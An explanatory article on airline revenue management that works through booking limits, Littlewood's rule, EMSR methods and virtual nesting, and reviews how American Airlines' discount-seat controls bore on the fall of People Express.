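# Airline revenue management analysts and the automation of booking limits

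## How an airline decides how many seats to sell at each fare

Airline revenue management, usually called yield management in the 1980s, is the practice of deciding which fares to offer on each flight, and for how many seats, to earn the most from a fixed number of seats. Since the 1980s, software has used demand forecasts to set most of the limits on cheap seats. Airlines still employ analysts to monitor a set of flights or markets and correct the system where they think it has gone wrong. Any change an analyst makes to a forecast, a system setting or a system result is called an override. The value of overrides is hard to judge. In *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management*, Rennie, Cleophas and colleagues (2019) examined practice at airlines and railways and found that analysts relied on intuition to decide when to intervene. They also noted that few studies had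 measured what the interventions achieved.

### Why cheap seats need a limit

An airline earns nothing from a seat left empty at departure, and carrying one more passenger costs very little. In *Revenue Management, Then and Now*, an undated Smith Business Insight interview, Jeff McGill, a management scientist at Queen's University in Canada, put that cost at about $20 for a flight from New York to Los Angeles. If a flight would otherwise leave half empty, almost any fare is worth taking.

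On a busy flight the same policy loses money, because people who want cheap tickets tend to book earlier than people who will pay a lot. A family might plan its holiday months ahead, while a consultant learns on Monday that a client wants a meeting on Thursday. If the airline has already sold every seat at the holiday fare, the consultant flies with another airline.

Airlines ran into this problem when they began mixing the two kinds of customer in one cabin. In the early 1970s BOAC, later part of British Airways, offered lower fares to passengers who booked at least 21 days ahead. According to *Revenue Management*, McGill and van Ryzin's 1999 survey of the research, an airline that held back too few seats for late customers turned away full-fare passengers (spill), while one that held back too many flew with empty seats it could have sold (spoilage). Reserving the same share of seats on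 every flight would not have solved this, because booking behavior varied with the route, season, day of the week and departure time.

Two common measures of an airline's success can mislead here. Load factor is the share of seats filled, and yield is the average fare per passenger per mile flown. Belobaba (2006), in *Introduction to the Airline Planning Process*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), illustrates the first with a 200-seat aircraft carrying 140 passengers, a load factor of 70 percent. An airline can push up either number and still earn less. In a second lecture that spring, Belobaba (2006), in *Introduction to Revenue Management*, worked through three ways of selling a 200-seat flight of 2,100 miles at fares from $120 to $420:

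| What the airline tries to raise | Passengers | Load factor | Average fare | Yield per passenger-mile | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 110 | 55% | $263 | 12.53 cents | $28,940 |
| Load factor | 160 | 80% | $189 | 8.98 cents | $30,160 |
| Revenue | 136 | 68% | $230 | 10.94 cents | $31,250 |

In this teaching example, the most profitable flight carries 40 passengers at $120. The load-factor policy would have filled more seats by taking 68, and the yield policy would have kept fares higher by taking only 15.

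### Fare classes, booking limits and nesting

To control how many seats it sells at each fare, an airline sorts its tickets into fare classes. Each class has its own price and conditions, and the airline opens or closes the whole class for sale at once. Classes are labeled by letter, with Y traditionally the full economy fare and letters such as B, M and Q standing for progressively cheaper tickets in the same cabin.

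Airlines attach conditions to cheap tickets to stop people who would pay more from buying them. Belobaba's fall 2008 MIT lecture, *Airline Revenue Management*, reproduced American Airlines' round-trip fares between Boston and Seattle on October 1, 2001. The cheapest economy ticket cost $458 and required booking 21 days ahead and staying over a Saturday night. A ticket with no such conditions cost $2,262. The Saturday-night rule was the most effective at keeping business travelers out of the cheap classes, but some could still meet the conditions, so the airline also had to limit how many cheap seats it sold.

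A booking limit is the most seats an airline will sell in a fare class and all cheaper ones combined. The protection level is the number of seats it holds back for customers who will pay more. On a 100-seat flight, a booking limit of 57 on the cheap class means a protection level of 43.

A booking limit caps sales in a class and all cheaper ones combined. Early reservation systems instead gave each class its own block of seats. In an example from Belobaba's 2006 revenue management lecture, a 140-seat cabin has 30 seats set aside for Y, 40 for B and 70 for M. When a 31st customer asks for a Y ticket, the airline refuses, even if dozens of the cheaper M seats are unsold. Nesting prevents this by letting more expensive classes draw on seats available to cheaper ones. The same cabin then has booking limits of 140 for Y, 110 for B and 70 for M. This protects 30 seats for Y and 70 for Y and B together,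 and the airline never turns down a full-fare customer while it has any seat left.

These limits apply to a leg, meaning one flight between two airports. A journey with a connection uses several legs, so later systems give the next seat on each leg an estimated value, called a bid price.

Some passengers never turn up, so airlines overbook, selling more tickets than there are seats. They weigh the cost of an empty seat against the cost of refusing someone at the gate. In the 2008 lecture, Belobaba said no-shows averaged 10 to 15 percent of final bookings on US domestic flights, and judged that good overbooking could raise revenue as much as good control of the fare mix.

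### Who sets the fares and who sets the limits

Different departments decide what a fare class costs and how many seats to sell in it. In *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021) studied this division of labor at a large US airline, using internal data on about 300,000 flights that departed between August 2018 and August 2019. A network planning department chose the routes, schedules and aircraft. The pricing department designed the fares and their conditions and monitored competitors' prices. The revenue management department forecast demand and ran the software that allocated seats to each fare. The researchers concluded from job advertisements and professional profiles that every major airline separates pricing from revenue management.

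Their example is an imaginary airline flying from London to Paris. The pricing department sets economy fares at $200, $150 and $100. The revenue management department forecasts how many people will buy at each fare. The optimizer, the software that turns forecasts, fares and capacity into booking limits, then calculates how many seats to offer at $100 before only the $150 and $200 tickets remain.

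Most of the price changes a traveler notices come from this second process. At the airline in the study, a fare on the menu typically changed once in two years, but the lowest price available on a typical flight changed nine times in the last 120 days before departure. Prices rose by more than 70 percent on average over that period. These changes happened mostly because cheap classes closed or reopened, or because advance-purchase deadlines passed.

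The split can also lead the departments to work against each other unintentionally. The pricing department may add a low fare to match a competitor's sale. But if the forecast shows enough demand at higher fares, the optimizer allocates no seats to the new fare, so customers never see it.

*Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand* (Laasri and Revol, 2025) describes how algorithms at Air France generate the permitted prices and analysts check them before the seat optimization begins. Laasri and Revol wrote the study in 2018 with data from the airline.

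### Littlewood's rule

The central calculation in seat control dates from October 1972, when Ken Littlewood of BOAC presented *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings* at a symposium of airline operations researchers. In the paper, which a journal reprinted in 2005, Littlewood proposed that an airline should maximize the revenue from a flight rather than the number of passengers on it. McGill and van Ryzin date the beginning of yield management to his rule for doing this.

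For example, an airline might sell a 100-seat flight at two fares, $400 and $160. Customers for the $160 fare book first, and there are plenty of them. The airline is not sure how many customers will pay $400, so it forecasts the number as a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 12.

Each time someone asks for a $160 ticket, the airline can either sell it or hold the seat for a $400 customer who may never come. Holding the seat is worth $400 multiplied by the chance that enough high-fare customers turn up to fill that seat.

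That chance falls with every extra seat held back. Thirty or more high-fare customers are quite likely, so the 30th protected seat has about an 80 percent chance of selling and an expected value of $319. The 40th has an even chance and is worth $200. By the 50th the chance is down to 20 percent and the expected value to $81, about half what a discount customer would pay on the spot. The airline should go on protecting seats until the two sides balance:

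$400 × (chance of selling the next protected seat at the high fare) = $160

The chance at the balancing point is therefore the low fare divided by the high fare, which here is 160 ÷ 400, or 0.4. On a normal curve, demand has a 40 percent chance of exceeding a value about 0.253 standard deviations above the mean. Here that value is 40 + 0.253 × 12, or just over 43, so the airline protects 43 seats and sets a booking limit of 57 on the cheap class.

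So the airline holds back slightly more seats than it expects to sell at the high fare, because it loses $240 when it sells a seat for $160 that it could have sold for $400, but only $160 when a seat it held back goes empty. If the low fare were $240, the ratio of the low fare to the high fare would be 0.6, and the airline would protect about 37 seats, fewer than the 40 it expects to sell at the high fare.

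The rule also shows how much money depends on getting a limit right. If discount customers would take every seat on offer, the flight earns $16,000 with no seats protected and an expected $23,750 or so with 43 protected. Protecting 40 instead would reduce expected revenue by only $60, protecting 30 by about $1,090, and protecting 60 by about $1,440. An analyst who moves a sensible limit by two or three seats therefore changes expected revenue very little.

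An error in the forecast changes the protection level by the same amount. Suppose a trade fair has raised the true average to 50 high-fare customers, but the forecast is still 40. The airline protects ten seats too few and can expect to lose about $660, or 2.5 percent of the revenue it could have had. An analyst who knows about the fair can prevent that loss by adding ten to the forecast. If there is no fair and the analyst adds ten anyway, the mistake costs about $570. Such adjustments raise revenue only if the total gains when analysts are right exceed the total losses when they are wrong.

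Real demand is often harder to predict than in this example, where the standard deviation is 30 percent of the mean. McGill and van Ryzin reported figures from 25 percent to more than 100 percent in airline data, depending on how finely the airline divides its flights and classes.

Littlewood's rule assumes a flight with one leg, two fare classes, no cancellations and no group bookings. It also assumes that all the low-fare customers book before any of the high-fare ones. Nobody takes this last assumption literally, but Laasri and Revol defend it as a worst case, because if a high-fare customer does book early, the airline sells that person a seat and loses nothing. McGill and van Ryzin also cite simulations from 1976 and 1983 in which the rule worked well when low-fare customers did not all book first, particularly if the airline applied it more than once before departure.

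Laasri and Revol think it is hard to justify the assumption that demand for one class is independent of demand for another. A business traveler who finds a $160 ticket on sale may well buy it, and a holidaymaker who finds the cheap class closed may pay more. When fare conditions no longer keep the classes apart, a system that ignores this behavior can base its forecasts on sales data distorted by its own errors. Cheap seats draw away customers who would have paid the high fare. The airline then records fewer high-fare sales, forecasts less high-fare demand and protects fewer seats, which puts more cheap seats on sale for the next departure. Researchers call this the spiral-down effect.

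### The loop from bookings to limits

An airline has to repeat the calculation many times for every flight, since tickets may go on sale 300 days or more before departure. Each cycle starts with data from the reservation system, which records bookings and cancellations by flight and fare class. A database stores these records with the history of earlier departures. Rennie and colleagues found analysts intervening even at this first stage, adjusting the reported data when a past flight looked abnormal so that a one-off event would not distort later forecasts.

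Booking history can understate demand because, once a fare class closes, the airline typically keeps no record of the people who would have bought a ticket in it. If the cheap class has a limit of 57 and sells 57, demand might have been 57 or 157. An airline that treated bookings as demand would underestimate demand for its most popular flights, so the system first estimates unconstrained demand, the number of people who would have booked if the class had stayed open.

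One way to do this uses the pace at which bookings normally arrive. If the class closed ten days before departure with 40 bookings, and comparable flights that stayed open had 80 percent of their bookings by that point, unconstrained demand was about 50. Weatherford and Pölt (2002) compared six of the competing techniques in simulations. As *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* (2023) points out, to make such corrections the airline needs to know when each class was open as well as how many seats it sold. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) still lists the problem among the things that complicate airline forecasting.

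The system uses the corrected history to forecast demand for each fare class on each future departure. An analyst who expects a football final, or who sees a competitor pull out of a route, can raise or lower the forecast. The optimizer then recalculates each limit from the adjusted forecast.

The optimizer then combines the forecasts with the fares and the aircraft's capacity to recommend booking limits. Littlewood's rule would be enough for two fare classes, but airlines use a dozen or so, and many rely on an extension of the rule called EMSR-b. At this stage the analyst can act on the recommendations directly by accepting, rejecting or replacing a limit.

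The limits go into the reservation system, which then only has to check whether a fare class is open when a customer asks for a seat. Each sale enters the booking record, and the cycle starts again.

Belobaba's 2008 lecture gives an example of how an airline revises booking limits as tickets sell. A 135-seat flight starts with a limit of 40 seats in its cheapest class, at $140. The system forecasts 27 passengers in the next class up, at $220. By the time the airline has sold 72 seats on the flight, the $220 class has 17 passengers booked and a forecast of 20 more. The optimizer then protects all 63 remaining seats for classes above the cheapest one, so the airline stops selling the $140 fare after 32 tickets. Belobaba attributes a substantial part of the revenue gain from controlling the fare mix to these revisions.

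The loop also makes overrides hard to judge afterwards. If an analyst closes a cheap fare class early, the closure changes who books, and those bookings become part of the history used for the next forecast. The airline does not see how the flight would have sold without the override.

### Why the work needs software

Airlines once relied mostly on people to decide how many seats to sell at each fare. Belobaba (1987) surveyed the practice of the time in *Airline Yield Management* and found that seat control depended on human judgment rather than systematic analysis.

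Large airlines had too many booking limits for analysts to check by hand. Belobaba's 2006 lecture describes a major US airline with 2,000 legs a day, ten fare classes and 300 days of departures open for booking, which makes 6 million booking limits in force at once. A person checking one every second would need almost 1,700 hours to get through them, and many would be out of date long before then. Staff also could not consider each request as it came in. McGill and van Ryzin cite a 1995 figure of 5,000 transactions a second at peak times in a large reservation system, which left milliseconds for each answer. Even the automated systems of the 1990s worked from limits calculated in advance instead of evaluating every request afresh.

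The volume has grown since, and at the airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, departments supplied the optimizer with 50 million inputs a day for 470 domestic routes alone. People could have looked at almost none of these. Airlines were already selective about manual intervention in forecasting in 1999, when McGill and van Ryzin wrote that they reserved it for exceptions, namely critical markets and changes in prices or competition that past bookings could not have predicted.

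## American Airlines and People Express, 1977 to 1992

American Airlines was one of the first carriers to hand control of discount seats to software, and its contest with People Express, a low-cost rival, became the standard story of what such software could do. The usual account, that American announced a set of restricted discount fares in January 1985 and People Express collapsed, is only partly supported by the airline's results and the newspapers of the time.

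### From overbooking to Super Savers

American's researchers worked on overbooking before the airline had many cheap seats to ration. Marvin Rothstein joined American in 1960 as manager of systems analysis. According to *History of OR/MS at American Airlines*, an undated account from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, some executives claimed the airline never overbooked deliberately, while others said the whole industry did it. Rothstein collected evidence that the second group was right, and in 1967 he and A. W. Stone presented American's method for deciding how many extra tickets to sell. A second INFORMS history, *A Brief History of Revenue Management and Pricing*, adds that Rothstein's team considered holding an auction at the airport when a flight was oversold and paying the lowest bidder to stay behind, but rejected the idea as impractical.

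Over the same years American and IBM built Sabre, a computerized reservations system that was fully operational by 1964. It ran on two mainframes in Briarcliff Manor, New York, connected to 1,500 terminals. From the mid-1970s American also put terminals in travel agencies. Sabre's records of how customers booked were much easier for researchers to analyze than paper cards.

American could make little use of this knowledge in setting fares, because a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled what airlines charged and where they flew. In the mid-1970s the board began letting charter companies sell seats for far less than the scheduled airlines charged. In response, Robert Crandall, then American's senior vice president of marketing, called a meeting in 1976 to look for ways to cut costs. His team noticed that American's planes were flying about half full, so the airline could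 sell millions more seats a year at almost no extra cost. In April 1977 American launched Super Saver fares, which customers had to buy in advance, and limited the number available on each flight.

At first American set aside 30 percent of the seats on every flight for discount fares. On a 150-seat aircraft that is 45 seats, too few for a Tuesday flight that would otherwise leave with 90 empty and too many for a Friday flight that could have sold 130 at full fare. American soon saw that a fixed share did not work, so it built databases and software to forecast and monitor demand. It also trained analysts to oversee the system and allocate the discount seats where demand was unusual.

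Delta was still allocating discount seats by hand in the early 1980s. In an undated profile by HSMAI, an association for hotel sales and marketing staff, the consultant Robert Cross recalled finding 50 people in the basement of the airline's reservations building who decided by gut feeling how many discount seats to put on each flight. Delta had 550,000 flights a year, or 11,000 per person. Someone working 2,000 hours a year would have had about 11 minutes for each flight, in total, over all the months it was on sale.

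Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978, and airlines gradually became free to choose their own routes and fares. New carriers entered the market, and Christopher Mayer, a former Federal Aviation Administration researcher, wrote in *Federal Aviation Administration Methodology* that their costs were often at least 50 percent below those of the established airlines. Most of the new carriers paid lower wages to non-union staff, flew older aircraft for more hours a day and cut back on service.

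### How American divided the problem

In the early 1980s American was investing millions of dollars in a new optimizer, later called DINAMO. Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow wrote in *Yield Management at American Airlines* (1992) that the full problem was too large and difficult to solve in one piece, so American split it into three smaller ones: overbooking, discount allocation and traffic management. All three authors worked for American Airlines Decision Technologies, the airline's operations research arm, which also sold such systems to other companies.

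The overbooking limit is the total number of tickets an airline will sell on a flight. In the earlier 100-seat example of Littlewood's rule, the airline protects 43 seats for customers paying $400 and sells up to 57 at $160. If it expects some passengers not to turn up, it might accept 108 bookings instead of 100.

Discount allocation divides those bookings among the fare classes. If the airline still holds 43 of them for the $400 customers, the booking limit on the cheap class rises from 57 to 65.

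Traffic management weighs local passengers, who take only one flight, against passengers connecting to another. Suppose a connecting passenger offers $300 for two flights. If the second flight has seats to spare, the airline earns more by accepting the $300 than by selling the seat on the first flight to a local passenger for $160. But if both flights will fill with local passengers, paying $160 on the first and $200 on the second, the connecting passenger displaces $360 in fares and the airline loses $60.

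American combined the three answers to decide how many seats to put on sale. Solving the parts separately made the calculation manageable but approximate, since each answer can affect the others. For instance, a passenger who will lose money by missing a flight is more likely to turn up than one with a refundable ticket, so the right amount of overbooking depends on how many restricted discount tickets the airline sells.

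Analysts still watched the results and reconsidered where American offered discounts. A lot could depend on noticing when the software went wrong. Around the start of 1995, Jackie Gallacher reported in the trade magazine *Airline Business* that a brief malfunction in American's system in 1988 had cost the airline $50 million. Gallacher presented this as a warning about analysts losing control of the technology. An airline revenue manager quoted in the article was more charitable, saying that at least American had known it had a problem.

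### The fares of January 17, 1985

People Express began flying from Newark, New Jersey, in 1981 with three planes. Its founder, Donald Burr, kept fares very low and charged separately for almost everything else, including $3 to check a bag and 50 cents for a cup of coffee. Time's *Air Pocket in the Revolution* (1986) reported that the airline carried 1 million passengers in 1981 and nearly 12 million in 1985. People Express offered just two fares on most routes, one for peak hours and one for off-peak.

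American could not afford to match these prices across a whole cabin. In February 1986 a People Express executive told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that his airline spent 5.2 cents to fly one seat one mile, compared with more than 7 cents at American. But if American kept charging far more than People Express, it would lose the customers who cared most about price.

On January 17, 1985, American announced its Ultimate Super Saver fares. A few days later, The Christian Science Monitor's *Air-fare discounts produce a bumpy ride for airline investors* (1985) reported that American, which it called the "champion of steady fares", was cutting coach fares by as much as 70 percent. The one-way fare from Chicago to Dallas fell from $265 to $79, according to The Flying Moose's *How American Airlines weaponised data*, a later blog post that drew on press reports from that week. The other major airlines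 matched the cuts immediately, and airline shares dropped. American denied that it was starting a fare war. The Monitor noted that airlines often lowered fares in winter, when fewer people fly.

The new tickets were nonrefundable, customers had to buy them in advance, and American limited how many it sold on each flight. This was much cheaper than a general price cut. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American flies a 150-seat plane with 80 passengers paying $250 each, for revenue of $20,000, and that People Express charges $100 on the same route. If American cuts every fare to $100, it earns at most $15,000, even with a full plane. If it instead sells 60 restricted tickets at $100, and ten of them go to people who would otherwise have paid $250, it earns $17,500 from the 70 remaining full-fare passengers and $6,000 from the discount tickets, for a total of $23,500, or 17.5 percent more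 than before.

The plan works only if most of the full-fare passengers keep paying full fare. In this example, the gain disappears once 24 of the 80 switch to the cheap ticket. The advance-purchase rule keeps many of them from switching, and the booking limit caps the revenue lost from those who do. The limit also lets the airline offer fewer discounts on busy flights. If 140 people would have paid $250, American could sell ten seats at $100 and still advertise the $100 fare.

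While People Express charged everyone on a flight the same price, any fare cut reduced what it earned from every passenger. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Airline's 2nd Increase of 1985 Due in June* (1985), People Express had to reduce its transcontinental fares after its rivals cut theirs, and then planned to raise them to restore its profits. From June 1985, an off-peak ticket from Newark to Los Angeles or San Francisco would cost $149 instead of $129, and a peak ticket $199 instead of $169. United and American were selling restricted tickets to the same cities for as little as $139. People Express could still claim the lowest unrestricted fares, but holidaymakers who could book ahead could fly for less on an airline that served meals.

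### Why People Express failed

Burr blamed the new fares for the airline's collapse. In a statement quoted in a 2017 MIT OpenCourseWare course, he said that People Express had made money since its launch "until American came at us with Ultimate Super Savers", and that it then began losing $50 million a month.

The reported results do not fit this account very well. *The Rise and Fall of People Express* (Taylor, November 1986) noted a small loss in the airline's first year. Profits were also falling before American acted. The table uses figures from the 1985 Los Angeles Times report, the same newspaper's *People Express Takes Record Loss* (1986), Time, and The Christian Science Monitor's *The turbulence People Express flew into* (1986). The result for early 1985 is derived from the first-half loss reported in Time and the second-quarter profit reported in the Los Angeles Times.

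| Period | People Express's result |
|---|---|
| 1983 | $10.4 million profit |
| 1984 | $1.7 million profit |
| October to December 1984 | $9 million loss |
| January to March 1985 | About $19 million loss |
| April to June 1985 | $13 million profit |
| October to December 1985 | $32.4 million loss, including Frontier |
| January to March 1986 | $58 million loss |
| April to June 1986 | $74.5 million loss |

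The loss at the end of 1984 came before the Ultimate Super Savers. AirlineGeeks' *Grounded* (2025) gives an even higher operating loss for one quarter of late 1984, roughly $14 million. The loss grew in early 1985, which fits Burr's account, although a company spokesman said at the time that "the expansion has hit us".

People Express returned to profit in the spring of 1985, earning $13 million, and its operating profit for the third quarter rose 91.5 percent. These are busy seasons for airlines, so the recovery does not prove that American's fares did no lasting harm. But it is hard to see how the fares alone could have ruined the company when it had two profitable quarters soon after American introduced them. Even the record loss of 1986 averaged about $25 million a month, half of Burr's figure.

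The heaviest losses began in the quarter when People Express bought Frontier Airlines, a full-service carrier based in Denver, for about $300 million. Frontier was already losing a fare war there against United and Continental. People Express removed Frontier's free meals and other amenities, but had to restore them after Frontier's business customers left for Continental. Time magazine wrote that People Express might have avoided financial trouble without this purchase. The Christian Science Monitor's *The people at People Express say 'bye to a dream*, published in the airline's last week, reported that Frontier had cost People Express $10 million a month for nearly nine months. That is close to $90 million, about half of the $165 million the group lost between October 1985 and June 1986.

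Growth was a problem even without Frontier. People Express bought 50 planes after Braniff failed and used them to enter cities where the largest airlines were strong, such as Chicago, Dallas and Atlanta. It filled 75 percent of its seats in 1983 but only 60 percent in the first part of 1986, when it needed about 65 percent to break even. The Monitor cited an estimate of 53 percent for May 1986. Burr told Time that the airline was "simply offering more than the public wants". It also had debts of between $800 million and $1 billion. In the same month as American's fare cuts, the president of People Express, Harold Paretti, and about a dozen other managers left to start a competing airline, according to the encyclopedia entry *People Express Airlines Inc*.

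Some of these explanations overlap with Burr's, since empty seats can come both from buying too many planes and from losing customers to a rival's discount. People Express's weak reservations technology made both problems worse. The big airlines had computer systems that linked them to at least 20,000 travel agents and let them sell many fares with different conditions. People Express sold few tickets in advance and often overbooked, and in the summer of 1986 it was still only preparing to list its schedule in American's and United's systems. Even if it had wanted to offer restricted discounts earlier, it would have had little booking history to help it decide how many to sell.

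The fare cuts probably did serious damage to People Express by removing the price advantage it needed to fill its growing fleet. The struggling airline then began running out of money after it bought Frontier. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the damage from the fare cuts was due to American's booking limits rather than the low fares themselves. American's revenue rose 14.5 percent and its profit 47.8 percent in the year after the announcement, but United lost $103 million and TWA $170 million in the first quarter of 1986 despite their good reservation systems. In the same quarter, American made $4.2 million, and Southwest, a low-fare airline that had grown more cautiously, made $7.1 million.

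People Express merged into Continental on February 1, 1987, just over two years after American announced the Ultimate Super Savers, though some accounts have it disappearing in 1985 or 1986. Burr had announced in June 1986 that all or part of the company might be for sale. Lee Cross (2023) recounts in *8/24/1986* that Frontier stopped flying on August 24 and filed for bankruptcy four days later, after a sale to United fell through. By November the Department of Transportation had approved the sale of People Express to Texas Air, Continental's owner.

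### How quickly other airlines followed

Near the end, People Express started to copy its rivals, deciding to give up its single-fare policy to improve its chances of survival. In August 1986, Stars and Stripes' *People Express to Cut Back Flights* (1986) reported that the airline was changing its price structure and would keep half the price of an advance-purchase discount ticket if the customer canceled, changed or failed to use it. The airline had little time left to learn how many discount seats to offer.

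The large airlines could match a competitor's fare in a few days, as they did in January 1985 and again the following winter. That winter, the Los Angeles Times' *Big Airlines Fire Another Salvo in Holiday Fare War* reported that American and United had cut one-way fares to as little as $29 on short flights and $129 on longer ones, and that Northwest had promised to match American's discounts. An airline that matched fares without good booking limits risked selling cheap seats to people who would have paid more. This risk grew as discounts spread. Mayer cites industry figures showing that discounted tickets accounted for 48 percent of passenger-miles on the major airlines in 1980 and 91 percent in 1987. The average discount grew from 43 to 62 percent over the same period.

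Delta began automating before the fight with People Express reached its peak. Robert Cross helped build software there to replace the guesswork done in its basement, and said that it brought in an extra $300 million in its first year. Cross had an interest in that figure, because he left in 1984 to found a consulting company that sold this expertise. Still, at least one large airline had its own reasons to automate before People Express fell.

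American helped its competitors catch up by selling them its methods. Its operations research group grew from 13 people in 1982 to about 75 in 1987 and about 700 by 1992. Qantas was one of the group's early outside clients. American estimated the benefit of its methods at $1.4 billion over three years, which was a strong selling point.

Yield management was shaping ticket prices around the world by December 1991, when the Los Angeles Times published *New Corporate Pricing Tool Could Be Costly to Consumers*. Industry experts told the newspaper that Pan American, which had just gone out of business, had never had a high-quality system. Their account fits the idea that airlines had to automate to survive, but Pan American had been in financial trouble for years and had already sold its Pacific routes to United.

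A consultant told Gallacher around the start of 1995 that most medium-sized and large airlines in the United States, Europe and Asia had software for overbooking and discount allocation on single flights. But Belobaba, interviewed for the same article, thought the vast majority of airlines were still missing much of the revenue that even these basic methods could earn.

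## From booking limits on single flights to prices for a whole network

Littlewood's rule applies to two fares on one flight. The airlines that automated seat control in the 1980s sold seats at far more than two fares, and many of their passengers changed planes at a hub. Researchers extended the rule to handle both complications. The extensions were expected to raise revenue, but most of them made it harder for an analyst to see why the system had rejected a booking.

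### More than two fares

McGill and van Ryzin credit Belobaba's 1987 thesis with extending the rule to any number of fare classes. Belobaba called the approach expected marginal seat revenue, or EMSR, meaning the fare multiplied by the chance of selling one more seat at that fare. *An Introduction to Revenue Management* (van Ryzin and Talluri, 2005) sets out its two versions, EMSR-a and EMSR-b.

The classes are numbered from the most expensive down. Their fares are f₁, f₂ and f₃, and the uncertain demands at those fares are D₁, D₂ and D₃. The protection level for class 1 is y₁, and the one for classes 1 and 2 together is y₂.

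Take a 100-seat flight with fares of $400, $250 and $160. The forecast for the $400 class is a normal distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 12, and the forecast for the $250 class has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. Both versions find y₁ with Littlewood's rule:

P(D₁ > y₁) = f₂ ÷ f₁ = 250 ÷ 400 = 0.625

On a normal curve, that point lies 0.319 standard deviations below the mean, so y₁ is 40 − 0.319 × 12, or about 36. The booking limit on the two cheaper classes combined is therefore 64.

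To find y₂, EMSR-a compares the $160 class with each more expensive class separately, and then adds the results:

P(D₁ > s₁) = f₃ ÷ f₁ = 160 ÷ 400, so s₁ = 43.0

P(D₂ > s₂) = f₃ ÷ f₂ = 160 ÷ 250, so s₂ = 26.4

y₂ = s₁ + s₂, or about 69

EMSR-b instead pools the more expensive classes into one imaginary class and applies Littlewood's rule once. The pooled class has a fare equal to the average of the real fares, weighted by forecast demand:

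f̄ = (40 × $400 + 30 × $250) ÷ 70 = $335.71

P(D₁ + D₂ > y₂) = f₃ ÷ f̄ = 160 ÷ 335.71 = 0.477

The pooled demand has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 15.6, which is the square root of 12² + 10². The balancing point lies 0.059 standard deviations above the mean, so y₂ is about 71 and the limit on the $160 class is 29. With more classes, the airline does the calculation once for each fare below the top one.

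Neither answer is exactly right. EMSR-a gives every class its own margin for uncertainty. If the airline split its $400 class into four classes at almost the same price, each with a mean demand of 10 and a standard deviation of 6, EMSR-a would protect 46 seats for the same customers against the $160 fare instead of 43. EMSR-b avoids this mistake by pooling the classes, but it values every protected seat at the same average fare. Some of those seats will earn $250 and others $400, and the airline will decide how many to keep for the $400 customers after it has seen how many $250 customers turned up.

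The exact solution, which several researchers published around 1990, takes that later decision into account. It keeps y₁ at 36 and sets y₂ so that

P(D₁ > y₁ and D₁ + D₂ > y₂) = f₃ ÷ f₁ = 0.4

This puts y₂ at about 72. If discount customers would take every seat on offer, the flight earns about $26,000 with the exact limits, roughly $7 less with EMSR-b, and about $40 less with EMSR-a.

The shortcuts can do worse than this. Van Ryzin and Talluri cite studies by Belobaba in which EMSR-b stayed within 0.5 percent of the best possible revenue, while EMSR-a fell short by nearly 1.5 percent in some cases. Tests on Lufthansa data, however, found neither method clearly better. McGill and van Ryzin write that the original EMSR method can perform arbitrarily badly when demand distributions are unusual.

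Airlines kept the shortcuts mainly because they had them first. They needed limits for many fare classes soon after deregulation, more than a decade before anyone published the exact answer, and their staff grew used to thinking in EMSR terms. Defenders of the shortcuts also argue that better forecasts are worth far more than better optimization. The earlier two-fare example supports this, since a forecast ten passengers too low cost about $660. Van Ryzin and Talluri reply that an airline can improve both, and that computing the exact limits is so easy that the objections to it are "often not entirely rational".

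An analyst can follow this whole calculation. The limits of 64 and 29 are numbers of seats on one flight, and the inputs are a few forecasts and fares. If the analyst expects ten more $250 customers and adds them to the forecast, the limit on the $160 class drops from 29 to 20 and the limit of 64 stays the same. The analyst could also set the limit to 20 directly, without changing the forecast.

### What a connecting passenger costs

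Booking limits set separately for each flight work poorly when a passenger needs seats on two flights. In Belobaba's example of a hub in Atlanta, a full-fare ticket from Boston to Atlanta costs $500, a discount ticket from Boston to Mexico City through Atlanta costs $650, and a deep-discount ticket from Boston to Tokyo through Atlanta costs $800.

A leg-based system sorts these customers by fare class, so on the flight to Atlanta it ranks the $500 passenger first and the $800 passenger last. As that flight fills up, the system closes the deep-discount class and turns away the $800 passenger to keep a seat for someone paying $500. If the flight to Tokyo has empty seats, the airline has lost $300.

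Ranking customers by their total fare would fix that case but run into the problem that American called traffic management. A full-fare ticket from Atlanta to Mexico City costs $400, so if both flights are busy, the $650 passenger could displace $900 in local fares. A system that handles each flight separately can't account for the second flight.

### Virtual nesting

In the 1980s, airlines could not set a separate limit for every combination of origin, destination and fare, because one flight might carry passengers on hundreds of these combinations and their reservation systems could control only a handful of classes. Some airlines began with a partial solution called segment control, which accounted for the whole journey only if the passenger stayed on the same flight through an intermediate stop.

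Virtual nesting could handle connecting itineraries in real airline networks. The airline sorts all the tickets that use a leg into a few hidden classes, or buckets, by how much money each ticket brings in. It then runs EMSR on the buckets instead of the public fare classes. American Airlines was one of the first carriers to use the method.

Belobaba's example uses connections through Frankfurt like Lufthansa's. On the flight from Nice to Frankfurt, a full-fare local ticket costs $450 and goes into bucket 6 of 10. The cheapest ticket from Nice to Hong Kong costs $499 and goes into the same bucket, so the system no longer rejects it just because it is a discount ticket.

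This version of virtual nesting is greedy because it favors passengers on long journeys even when the second flight is full. Displacement-adjusted virtual nesting corrects this by subtracting from the fare the estimated value of the seat the passenger would take on the other leg. The table uses Belobaba's fares and buckets, and an assumed value of $400 for the next seat from Frankfurt to Hong Kong.

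| Nice–Hong Kong ticket | Fare | Bucket by total fare | Value after subtracting $400 | Bucket after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | $1,415 | 1 | $1,015 | 2 |
| B | $975 | 2 | $575 | 5 |
| M | $770 | 3 | $370 | 7 |
| Q | $590 | 5 | $190 | 9 |
| V | $499 | 6 | $99 | 10 |

The local full-fare passenger stays in bucket 6 and now outranks three of the five Hong Kong fares. If the flight to Hong Kong were half empty, the displacement cost would be close to zero and the original ranking would still apply.

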